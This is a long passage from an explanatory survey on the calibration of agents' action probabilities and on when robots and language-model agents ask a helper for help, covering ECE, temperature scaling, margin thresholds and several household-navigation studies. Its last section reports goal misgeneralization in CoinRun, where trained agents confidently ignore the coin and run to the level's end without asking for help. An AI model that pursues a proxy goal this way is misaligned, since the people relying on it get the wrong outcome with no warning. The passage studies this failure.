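Anyone with a record of a policy's decisions and the right answers can check its probabilities, however it was trained. The usual tool is a reliability diagram, which sorts the decisions into bins by confidence, normally the maximum probability, and plots the share of correct decisions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A well-calibrated policy's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

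The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of decisions in bin m and N is the total. An ECE of 0.10, or 10%, means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

A reliability diagram with the margin on the horizontal axis needs a different vertical axis, because the margin isn't meant to equal the chance of being right. For example, a calibrated agent with two actions and a margin of zero is right half the time. The margin predicts the first choice's chance of being right minus the runner-up's. The vertical axis can therefore show the average score in each bin, where a decision scores +1 if the first choice was right, −1 if the runner-up was right and 0 if neither was. If the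 top two probabilities are correct, the average score in each bin equals the average margin, however many actions there are, so the results can again be compared with the diagonal.

Here is an invented record of 1,000 decisions:

| Margin | Decisions | Average margin | First choice right | Runner-up right | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 200 | 0.10 | 45% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
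| 0.2 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.40 | 55% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE for the margin is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.155, which is poor. Most of the error comes from large margins. With ε = 0.2, the agent asks only in the first row, where the margin is nearly correct. But in the last row it acts alone with an average margin of 0.90 and makes 100 mistakes, almost as many as the 110 in the first row.

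### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before applying the softmax. Its users choose T once, to minimise the cross-entropy loss on examples kept out of training. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. In the room with two doors, where the logits were 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and −1.0, the effect is:

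| T | Left door | Right door | Margin | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The left door has the highest probability at every temperature, so a robot that never asks behaves the same at each one. A robot with ε = 0.1 asks at T = 1 and T = 2 but not at T = 0.5. Anyone who rescales the logits therefore has to choose ε again.

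Temperature scaling divides every logit by T, so it also divides every logit margin by T and leaves their order unchanged. Cattelan and Silva therefore don't apply it to the logit margin when ranking decisions. With two actions, the probability margin is tanh(logit margin/(2T)), which rises with the logit margin, so its order doesn't change either. With more than two actions, the order of the probability margins can change. Suppose a robot has ten available actions in both a passage and a hall. In the passage, the top two actions have logits of 2.4 and 1.4, and the other eight are at −7.6. In the hall, the top action is at 2.4 and the other nine are at 0. At T = 1, the probability margin is smaller in the passage (0.46) than in the hall (0.50), but at T = 2 it is larger in the passage (0.24) than in the hall (0.19).

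| T | Margin in the passage | Margin in the hall | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.92 | Passage |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | Passage |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.19 | Hall |

In the hall, increasing the temperature raises the probability of all nine alternatives, which together take a large share of the total. In the passage, eight of the nine start with so little probability that they still have very little at T = 2. A robot with one question left would therefore ask it in the passage at T = 1 but in the hall at T = 2, even though only the temperature has changed.

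Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, showed this sensitivity for the maximum probability and entropy. On an artificial problem with four classes, they multiplied an ideal classifier's logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4, which is the same as using temperatures of 10, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. This left the classifier's choices unchanged but altered how well the scores picked out its mistakes. They also proved that, as the multiplier grows, both scores come to rank inputs in the same order as the logit margin. The gap between the top two probabilities does too, because at a very low temperature the other options' probabilities are negligible compared with the runner-up's.

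### Measurements on classifiers and robots

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of roughly 4% to 10% on most of the image and text classifiers they tested. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had the highest ECE, 16.53%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.26%. A much older five-layer design had an ECE of 4.85% on the same photographs without temperature scaling.

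This seems odd, since these networks minimise the same loss that should make an imitator's probabilities match the true frequencies. Guo and colleagues argue that a large network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly and then lower its loss on them further by becoming more confident. In one run, the error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them rose. A robot that has memorised its demonstrations could become overconfident in the same way.

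The 2017 results suggested that calibration got worse as accuracy improved. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that later research found that more accurate classifiers are generally better calibrated, though distribution shift remains a problem. They asked whether greater accuracy also goes with better calibration in robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. OpenVLA, for example, chooses one token for each of seven parts of a movement, such as rotating the wrist or closing the gripper.

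Zollo and Zemel tested four such models on simulated household tasks, with 500 trials for each combination of a model and a set of tasks. They averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the first movement and compared the result with whether the robot completed the task. These are some of their 22 results:

| Model | Example from the task set | Success rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Put the soup in the basket | 88.0% | 0.060 |
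| OpenVLA | Open the middle drawer | 75.8% | 0.151 |
| OpenVLA | Put both soup and sauce in the basket | 53.2% | 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | Put the soup in the basket | 93.6% | 0.046 |
| NORA | Put the soup in the basket | 96.0% | 0.210 |
| UniVLA | Pick up a bowl in a described place | 97.2% | 0.162 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated where they succeeded more often. NORA and UniVLA did not clearly follow this pattern. NORA's calibration error of 0.210 must be mostly *under*confidence, because a robot that succeeds 96% of the time can't be overconfident by much. If its margins were similarly low, it would often ask for help it didn't need. Zollo and Zemel suggest that NORA and UniVLA may differ because their tokens stand for compressed or hidden codes, so a token's probability is less directly tied to a particular movement.

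A robot policy like OpenVLA also has seven margins at each step, which must be combined somehow. The study covers only token probabilities, but its results suggest that relying on the least certain token is risky. Using the lowest probability instead of the average raised the mean ECE across the models from 0.137 to 0.270. ECE also differed by up to a factor of two between parts of a movement, and rescaling each part separately reduced the error by almost 20% in some cases compared with a single correction for all parts.

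The wording of the instruction also affects calibration. Zollo and Zemel generated 20 rewordings of each instruction and averaged the robot's confidence over them, while the robot still acted on the original. This reduced OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the bowl tasks, so some of the robot's apparent doubt or certainty about the task was a reaction to particular words. All these robots worked in simulation on tasks like those they had trained on, and calibration may well be worse elsewhere.

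### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Language models first learn by imitation, predicting the next word of text that people wrote. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why this should produce good calibration. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on the whole set would reduce its loss. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. It is plausible that training finds such simple corrections, but this is an assumption.

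Their tests covered mathematics and trivia, in over 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all models with no further training were well calibrated if they answered immediately, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family, the original model and a version fine-tuned by imitation were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer.

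On grade-school mathematics, step-by-step reasoning instead made the models without further training underconfident. The most common sampled answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. An agent that computed its margin from such samples would often ask for help when its first choice was correct.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, followed a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model through GRPO. Before this training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to the words in its correct answers than to the words in its wrong ones. Afterwards both were higher and the gap between them was smaller. Rewarding entropy reduced this damage, and penalising entropy increased it. The sharpening wasn't necessary for good performance either. When they held entropy near its original level,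 the model became more accurate on competition problems than the one they had left to sharpen.

The evidence on fine-tuning by imitation is mixed. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to predict people's next "like" and measured an ECE of only 0.0056, so imitation can produce probabilities that closely match how often people make each choice. But *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that repeated passes over the training data raised the probabilities of most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning, by imitation or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, made calibration worse. Good calibration probably depends on stopping training before the model memorises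 its examples.

### Mistakes that rescaling cannot repair

Temperature scaling can repair poor calibration, but it can't help a policy that is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct choices.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a confidence and the outcome, counting a correct decision as 1 and a mistake as 0. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) splits it, in a well-known way, into a calibration error and a remainder, which is large when decisions with the same confidence turn out differently.

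Suppose a robot that chooses between two actions has a confidence of 0.98 in half its decisions and is right in 90% of them. In the other half, its confidence is 0.90 and it is right in 78%. The calibration error is the average of 0.08² and 0.12², or about 0.010. The remainder of the mean squared error is the average of 0.90 × 0.10 and 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.131. A temperature of 1.77 turns 0.98 into 0.90 and 0.90 into 0.78, which reduces the calibration error almost to zero. The margins fall from 0.96 and 0.80 to 0.80 and 0.55, so each now roughly equals the share of right decisions minus the share of wrong ones. But the remainder is still 0.131, because rescaling keeps the same decisions together in each half. Mistakes in the more confident half still have the same margin as correct choices.

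A single temperature removed most of the calibration error in the overconfident classifiers of 2017, so the problem was largely that their probabilities were wrongly scaled. Jin and colleagues' result is more worrying for an agent that asks for help, because the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers had narrowed. Dividing the logits by a constant adds no information about which answers are wrong, so better information has to come from elsewhere, such as different training or another score.

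### From single steps to whole tasks

Even perfect calibration at every step doesn't give the probability of completing a task, which also depends on whether mistakes are independent and whether they can be corrected. Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions on a journey, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. If its mistakes are independent and any one of them makes the journey fail, it succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If its mistakes are still independent but it can recover from half of them, the probability is 60%. If all its mistakes come from misunderstanding the directions on one journey in 20, it succeeds 95% of the time.

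Whether an agent can recover from a wrong step depends on the task, but recovery is common in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents often repeat a failed action or make a new plan, so one wrong step doesn't settle the outcome. For tasks where a single failure ruins the whole run, *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes using the lowest confidence at any step as one measure of the run's reliability.

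A step, such as choosing which way to go round a table, can also look doubtful without affecting the outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that learned from people who opened and closed its empty gripper at random as it moved.

They propose learning the chance of success directly from the sequence of action probabilities and a record of which runs succeeded. Their method uses temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction to agree with the one made a moment later, so that earlier predictions come to reflect the outcome. Earlier work on robots had concluded that action probabilities were not enough to predict success. With this method, predictions based on those probabilities matched or beat a leading failure detector that uses the network's internal activity. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the task, but extracting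 it required labelled runs.

An estimate of the chance of failure can help an agent decide whether to defer a whole task. To decide whether to ask a single question, the agent also needs to know whether an answer would improve its next step. For example, a robot might expect to fail because its battery is low, and asking which door to take wouldn't help.

Confidence can also be more reliable at some stages of a task than at others. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked language-model agents to state their confidence during long tasks. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their average had fallen to 65%, still far too high. In Zollo and Zemel's robots, confidence based on token probabilities was best calibrated around the middle of a task. Calibration then levelled off or got worse, partly because a robot could still be confident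 about its next movement after a failure it couldn't undo. In one trial, a robot knocked over the wine bottle it was supposed to put on a rack, but its confidence had dropped sharply before it touched the bottle, early enough for a person to step in.

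## Simulated household agents that ask an oracle

The most direct test of the margin rule is to give an agent a helper and count how many more tasks it completes. Researchers have mostly done this in simulated homes, with an oracle as the helper. Agents usually complete more tasks when they can ask, but a correct answer can help at almost any moment, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from asking at the right ones.

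### Following directions in unseen buildings

The robot built by Chi and colleagues follows directions from Room-to-Room, a collection of 21,567 written descriptions of routes through photorealistic indoor scenes. It makes about five moves per route and succeeds if it stops within three metres of the target. It was trained in 61 buildings, partly by imitating the shortest path and partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for success and −2 for failure. The main test used 2,349 directions in 11 buildings not used in training.

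The oracle always answered with the next step on the shortest path to the target. These are the results of adding the margin rule in the unseen buildings:

| Threshold ε | Success rate | Questions per task | Gain per question | Gain per extra question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.471 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.695 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
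| 0.4 | 0.756 | 1.68 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.807 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

At ε = 0.5 the robot completed 81% of the routes instead of 47%, but it asked roughly two questions for every five moves.

Each question added about 0.17 to the success rate, or roughly one extra successful journey for every six questions. The gain was almost the same at every threshold. The last column, which divides each rise in success by the number of extra questions, shows no downward trend.

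### Why the returns did not diminish

If smaller margins marked more useful questions, the questions added by each increase in ε would be worth less than the earlier ones. When a calibrated policy gives two actions nearly all the probability, the robot has a 47.5% chance of being wrong at a margin of 0.05 and a 27.5% chance at 0.45. The questions added by raising ε from 0.4 to 0.5 should therefore be worth little more than half as much as those asked at ε = 0.1. In the experiment they were worth the same, so among margins below 0.5, a smaller margin doesn't seem to have meant a more useful question.

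In familiar buildings, the questions asked at the smallest margins were among the least useful. Questions asked at ε = 0.1 added 0.11 each, while the extra questions asked when ε was raised from 0.1 to 0.4 added about 0.19 each. Some of the smallest margins may have come from ties between equally good routes, where an answer changes nothing.

The value of one answer can depend on another, so poor ranking isn't the only possible explanation. Suppose a route has two forks, the robot guesses at each one unless it gets an answer, and either mistake makes it fail. It succeeds 25% of the time with no answers, 50% with one and 100% with both. The second answer raises the success rate by twice as much as the first, and this effect could hide a decline in the value of individual questions.

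The gain in success per question must also fall somewhere above ε = 0.5. A robot that asked at every step would follow the shortest path and always arrive, using five or six questions, provided the oracle also told it when to stop. The remaining 0.19 of success would therefore take another three or four questions, each adding about 0.05 or 0.06. By this rough calculation, an answer raises success about three times as much when the margin is below 0.5 as when it is above. The margin may well separate doubtful decisions from safe ones without usefully ranking the doubtful ones.

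Even that is uncertain, because Chi and colleagues did not test a robot that asks at random, which has proved a strong control in other environments. Such a robot might also gain most from its first few questions, because the oracle has the target's location and a single answer can turn a lost robot back towards it, whatever the margin. The experiment shows that correct answers help a great deal, but not how much of that help depends on using the margin to decide when to ask.

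### An agent that learned when to ask

Chi and colleagues also built an alternative agent with "ask" as an extra action. It learned by reinforcement learning when to ask, with a penalty of 0.1 to 0.5 for each question. It earned rewards for getting closer to the target and for staying near the described route. Without the reward for staying near the route, it asked at every step.

The two agents did about equally well when questions made up the same share of their actions. At a share of 21% or 22%, for example, the margin agent succeeded on 69.5% of journeys and the learned agent on 71.0%. But the learned agent took longer routes, so it asked more questions per journey at the same share. In unseen buildings, the margin agent succeeded on 80.7% of journeys with 1.99 questions per journey, while the learned agent succeeded on 73.2% with 1.92.

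The order was reversed in familiar buildings, where the learned agent reached 0.790 with 1.25 questions and the margin agent 0.759 with 1.34. At the same penalty, the learned agent asked more questions in unseen buildings, 1.92 compared with 1.25. The unaided robot's success rate was eight percentage points lower in unseen buildings, but the margin agent at ε = 0.5 asked only slightly more questions there, 1.99 compared with 1.95, because its margins did not shrink enough to reflect the extra mistakes.

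Answers can also help an agent on later journeys. Chi and colleagues let the learned agent ask for help while following 1,500 of the unseen directions, trained it further on the corrected journeys, and then tested it in the same buildings with no helper. It succeeded on 55.4% of the new routes, compared with 50.4% for an agent that had instead practised on routes with machine-written directions. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) describes a navigation agent that words its own questions and keeps what it learns in a lasting memory of the building. If one answer can prevent several later questions, counting only its effect on the current journey undervalues it.

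### Wrong answers

People make mistakes when they give directions, so Chi and colleagues also made the oracle answer wrongly some of the time. Its wrong answers tended to point close to the right direction, as a person's might. They tested the margin agent at ε = 0.5 and the learned agent with its lowest penalty, both in unseen buildings:

| Wrong answers | Margin agent: success | Margin agent: questions | Learned agent: success | Learned agent: questions |
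|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.807 | 1.99 | 0.732 | 1.92 |
| 10% | 0.743 | 1.99 | 0.731 | 2.25 |
| 20% | 0.688 | 1.99 | 0.731 | 2.69 |
| 30% | 0.619 | 1.99 | 0.732 | 3.55 |
| 40% | 0.562 | 1.94 | 0.722 | 4.44 |

The margin agent lost its lead at an oracle error rate somewhere between 10% and 20%. At 40%, it did only as well as it had with a perfect oracle at ε = 0.1, although it asked more than three times as many questions.

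The margin doesn't depend on the helper's reliability, so the robot kept asking an unreliable source. Someone who knew the helper's error rate could have lowered ε. By Chow's rule, if the helper is wrong 40% of the time, the robot should ask only when its own chance of a mistake is above 40%, even if asking carries no penalty. In a two-way choice, that means a margin below 0.2. Chi and colleagues kept ε at 0.5, so some of the damage may have come from that setting rather than the rule.

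The learned agent asked more questions as the answers got worse. Chow's rule implies the opposite for a single decision, but a robot on a journey can ask again after a wrong answer sends it the wrong way. This is probably how the agent kept its success rate up, though it needed an average of 4.44 questions on a journey that normally takes about five moves.

Learning to ask can also make an agent dependent on its helper. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Good Time to Ask*, trained agents to search simulated kitchens for objects such as apples and bowls. An agent could ask whether the object was in view, and the answer marked the object's position in the image. An agent that had a helper throughout its training found 71% of familiar objects in familiar kitchens when it could ask, but 5% when it couldn't. An agent that had never learned to ask found 35%.

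Leaving the helper out of a quarter of the training episodes mostly solved this problem, with success rates of 72% with help and 34% without. But when both the kitchen and the object were new, this agent found only 9% with help, against 26% for the one that had always had a helper. A robot that gets the margin rule after training has no such dependence, because without a helper it is simply the original robot. (Zhang and colleagues describe Chi and colleagues' rule the wrong way round, with the robot asking when the difference is *above* the threshold.)

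The agents in the kitchens also asked many questions that they didn't seem to need. In familiar conditions, the agent that always had a helper asked 58% of its questions when it should already have had a good idea of where the object was. This figure probably overstates the share of unnecessary questions, because it assumes that the agent remembered everything it had seen. Imperfect answers hurt performance here too. When Zhang and colleagues distorted the outline of the object in the helper's answers, the same agent's success rate fell from 71% to 59%.

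### When to ask and what to ask

An answer that names the next action always addresses the agent's doubt about what to do. A person is more likely to answer a specific question, such as where the knife is, so the agent also has to choose a good question, as well as a good time to ask it.

The benchmark *DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tests when agents ask for help and what they ask, using simulated household tasks such as "Cut the tomato with a knife". An agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn, and an oracle answers by filling in a template with the simulator's data. One agent uses the margin between its top two action probabilities to decide when to ask. If the smallest margin in its sequence of actions is below 0.5, it receives a randomly chosen relevant question and the answer.

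Using the smallest margin in a sequence makes longer tasks more likely to trigger a question. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a margin below 0.5, a 20-step sequence has a 64% chance of triggering one. Work on a related signal, action entropy, suggests that one uncertain step may not mean much. *AdaNav* (2025) found that failed journeys tended to have high entropy for long stretches, while brief spikes were also common in successful ones.

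Gao and colleagues compared several ways of asking. These are the results in rooms that the agent had not seen in training:

| Timing | Question | Success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 18.3% | 0 |
| At the start | Random | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| Small margin | Random | 29.5% | 0.52 |
| Small margin | Learned | 33.0% | 0.31 |
| At the start | Learned | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Every 5 steps | Learned | 33.6% | 0.71 |
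| Every 10 steps | Learned | 32.4% | 0.36 |
| At the start | All of them | 32.0% | 3.24 |

The agent that never asks also never trained with questions and answers, so the answers may not explain the whole gap between it and the other agents. Random questions at the start are a fairer comparison for the margin. Margin timing used about a third fewer questions, and its success rate was 1.6 percentage points higher, or about 22 of 1,363 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. Elsewhere in the study, random questions at the start scored 28.4%. The margin had a clearer advantage in familiar rooms, at 46.6% against 39.9%.

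What the agent asked made more difference. The learned questioner is a separate network trained first to copy the questions people chose and then by reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for each question. With margin timing, replacing random questions with learned ones raised success by 3.5 points and reduced the number of questions from 0.52 to 0.31. This makes sense because a small margin shows that the agent is unsure which action to take, but not which fact would help it decide. For example, hearing that the knife is silver won't help an agent that doesn't know which way to turn.

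Changing when the learned questioner could ask had less effect on success. Margin timing scored 0.6 points lower than giving it a chance to ask every five steps, with less than half as many questions. It scored 0.6 points higher than giving it a chance every ten steps, with slightly fewer questions. So in this benchmark, margin timing mainly reduced the number of questions. The margin doesn't account for all of that reduction, because the learned questioner could decline to ask when given the chance.

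The learned questioner also adapted when the oracle ignored half of all questions about location. It asked fewer of those and more about direction, and success fell from 33.6% to 32.2%. With random questions, success fell by 2.4 points under the same condition. A later system, *HELPER-X* (2024), gained 2.48 points in DialFRED's unseen rooms when its language model could ask questions.

### Entropy as the signal

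*ELBA* (Shen, Bis and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy in longer household tasks, such as boiling a potato. The agent considers asking when the entropy of its action probabilities is above 0.9. When it is about to handle an object, high entropy over the possible objects can also prompt a question. A second version treats a large gradient as a sign of doubt. The gradient's size measures how strongly the network's internal state would have to change to fit its own prediction better.

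In the room with two doors, if two actions have a probability of 0.5 each, the margin is zero, so an agent using a margin threshold would ask for help. The entropy is only 0.69 in natural logarithms, so an agent using an entropy threshold of 0.9 would not. It would ask only if other actions were also likely enough to raise the entropy above 0.9.

In unseen rooms, success rose only slightly, from 4.9% without questions to 5.7% with entropy and 5.1% with the gradient. In a test in familiar rooms, the entropy version asked an average of 44 questions per task. An agent that asked every three steps did better there but asked 102, while agents that asked at other fixed intervals generally did worse. Shen and colleagues did not test the margin, so their results can't show which of the three signals is best.

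The agent asked many of its questions at the wrong time. In a small user study, participants judged 81% of the questions relevant to the task but only 61% relevant to the step at which the agent asked them. In one failed task, the agent asked about the colour of a cabinet while it was still trying to pick up the salt shaker that belonged inside.

The agent also checks each answer before using it, and goes ahead with the question only if the answer reduces its uncertainty. This check can filter out useless answers, but a wrong answer can also make an agent more confident. In another failure, the answer described a white table as black, and the agent walked towards a black object.

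### Looking again before asking

An agent may be able to resolve its uncertainty without asking a person. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a robot that is given a request such as "Find the picture" in a home with several pictures. When the robot sees a candidate, a vision-language model describes it, then answers questions about the details with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The robot drops any detail for which the entropy over these three answers exceeds 75% of the maximum.

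This threshold has the same weakness with two-way ties. If "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5 and "I don't know" has none, the entropy is 63% of the maximum, so the robot treats the answer as certain. A margin rule with any threshold above zero would mark this answer as uncertain.

This robot decides when to ask its user by using a language model's score rather than entropy. The score rates how well the candidate fits what the user has said so far. At 7 or above the robot stops, below 5 it moves on, and in between it asks. A score in the middle band is rather like a small margin between "this is the one" and "this is not".

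The robot succeeded in 6.7% of searches for kinds of object that rival systems had not seen in training, while the same navigation system without questions never succeeded. The robot succeeded in 14.4% of searches on a set of objects with unusual names. Successful searches took fewer than two questions on average. In a separate test, removing two parts of the robot's perception, the self-questioning and the rule for skipping poor matches, lowered success from 14.5% to 9.2% and raised the number of questions from 1.7 to 3.6.

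Taioli and colleagues also checked whether their simulated user was realistic, which few of these studies do. Twenty people answered the robot's questions in 40 selected searches. The robot's success rate was 42.5% both with people and with the simulated user, but it asked people slightly more questions on average (1.29 against 1.10).

When its action entropy is above a threshold, the navigation agent in *HiRO-Nav* (2026) reasons step by step and chooses again. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates two causes of doubt by considering several interpretations of the user's request. If the likely next action differs between them, the agent asks the user. If it remains unsure under each interpretation, it checks the facts itself. At the two doors, the margin would be near zero for either cause of doubt.

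### Newer learned agents and helpers who use words

Recent work has mostly trained agents to ask instead of adding a threshold after training. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues trained a small multimodal language model to handle requests such as "Bring the cup" in homes with several cups (*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, 2025). At each step the agent chooses one of 116 skills, such as picking up an apple, or asks a yes-or-no question. During training, a second language model, given full information about the home, identified which questions would narrow down the choice, and the agent earned a reward for asking them.

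The agent succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in unseen homes and 65.2% of new kinds of task, which required it to tell more objects apart. A version that earned a reward only for finishing the task never succeeded, presumably because it almost never finished one by luck and so had nothing to learn from. A version that copied example runs succeeded in 48.2% of tasks in unseen homes and 34.1% of the new kinds. On the new kinds, this version asked only 0.8 times the minimum number of questions needed.

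The successful agent instead asked too many questions, about 2.6 times the minimum in unseen homes, despite a penalty for extra ones. Allowing it more questions in training raised its success rate further. The results show that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to ask useful questions. Ramrakhya and colleagues did not compare the agent with one that asks when its margin is small, so it is unclear whether it chooses better moments to ask than a threshold would.

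When helpers reply in words, the agent also has to understand the answer. In *DialNav* (2025), a remote guide works out where the robot is from the robot's description of the room, then gives directions. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) improved both the robot and the guide in *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*. Their robot asks when its confidence is below a threshold. As they raised the threshold to 0.9, success kept rising in familiar buildings. In unseen buildings, success levelled off at a threshold of about 0.5, while the number of questions kept growing. At 0.9, the robot reached 29% of its targets in unseen buildings and asked 11 questions per task.

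Chi and colleagues' robot showed no such levelling off, but its oracle named an action that the robot could carry out immediately. Han and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guide's answers may limit success in unseen buildings. When people wrote the questions, the guide located the speaker to within three metres only 35% of the time in unseen buildings, compared with 49% in familiar ones.

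The robot's ability to follow directions probably matters too. In a trial with ten members of the research group, people who navigated unseen buildings with the trained guide's help reached 44% of their targets. When the robot navigated and people guided it, it reached 20%. Han and colleagues describe one journey where the guide correctly located the robot and gave it good directions, but the robot failed to follow them.

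## Agents in unfamiliar environments

A robot in a building it hasn't seen before still encounters doors and corridors, and it performs the task it practised. Some other changes are harder to notice. If something new in the environment requires a different action but doesn't affect the policy's output, the gap between the top two action probabilities stays large and the agent makes a mistake without asking for help.

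### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

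Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agents had learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. This failure is hard to detect from the margin, because the agent is confident about how to go right. If its policy gives "right" a probability of 0.95 and "jump" 0.03, the margin is 0.92 whether or not there is a coin overhead.

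Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, gave such an agent a helper. The helper was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked, this expert chose its next action. They tested five scores on 1,000 levels:

- the maximum probability
- the highest logit
- the probability of the action the agent took, which it samples and which is therefore not always the most probable one
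- the logit of that action
- the entropy

Trinh and colleagues did not include the margin among the scores they tested, but it comes from the same action distribution. They varied each score's threshold to compare the scores at equal asking rates.

All five scores helped, even when the agent asked very rarely, and there was no significant difference between them. But the timing was poor, because the agent asked mostly when it reached the far wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

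Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may realise at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that in training the level ended as soon as the agent got the coin beside the wall. The agent hardly ever had to choose an action there without a coin, so its action probabilities may have been spread out because training had never shaped them.

### Why asking at random did better

Trinh and colleagues also tested an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. It did significantly better than the agents using the five scores.

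They suspect that random asking brings in the expert earlier. Suppose the agent passes the coin after 40 steps, reaches the wall after 80 and stays there until time runs out at step 200. If it asks 40 questions, all at the wall, it gets no help before passing the coin. If it asks at random on 20% of steps, it asks about eight times before passing the coin. If the expert only needs to act on one of the five steps nearest the coin for the agent to get it, random asking works 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

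Asking for help at the wall is probably also less useful, because each answer covers only one step. The expert may move the agent left towards the coin, but the agent's policy then takes over and is likely to send it right again. *CoinRun* (2023), a study named after the game, describes a similar agent that jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin visible behind it.

Comparing a rule with random asking at the same rate is an important control because it shows whether the rule picks better moments than chance. The five scores failed this test, but all of them would have looked successful if compared only with the unaided agent.

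### Does the agent's network register the coin?

Random asking was still far from the best possible. To estimate how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on the test levels themselves. At each step, a reference policy chose whether to use the agent's action or the expert's. One saw the screen. The other saw only the features in the second-to-last layer of the agent's network, from which the network computes its logits. This is how often each used the expert:

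| What the reference policy saw | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did much better than asking for help at random. They also did better than the expert playing alone, so the expert had weaknesses. But only the first policy's requests depended on the coin. The second tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, and let the expert decide how to jump.

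The second policy was rewarded for getting the coin, so training would have favored using any information about the coin in its input. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If that is right, two screens that differ only in the coin produce the same features, logits and margin. Choosing a different score or threshold would not help, because any score computed from those logits would also be the same for both screens.

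Langosco and colleagues had found something similar in their own agents. Each agent had a policy and a value estimate, which is a prediction of its future reward. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

Other results suggest that the coin has some influence on agents of this kind. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible, and their agents missed it slightly less often. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.5%. The agents probably collected most of those coins by accident, but perhaps not all. The coin may have affected these policies too weakly to change most decisions.

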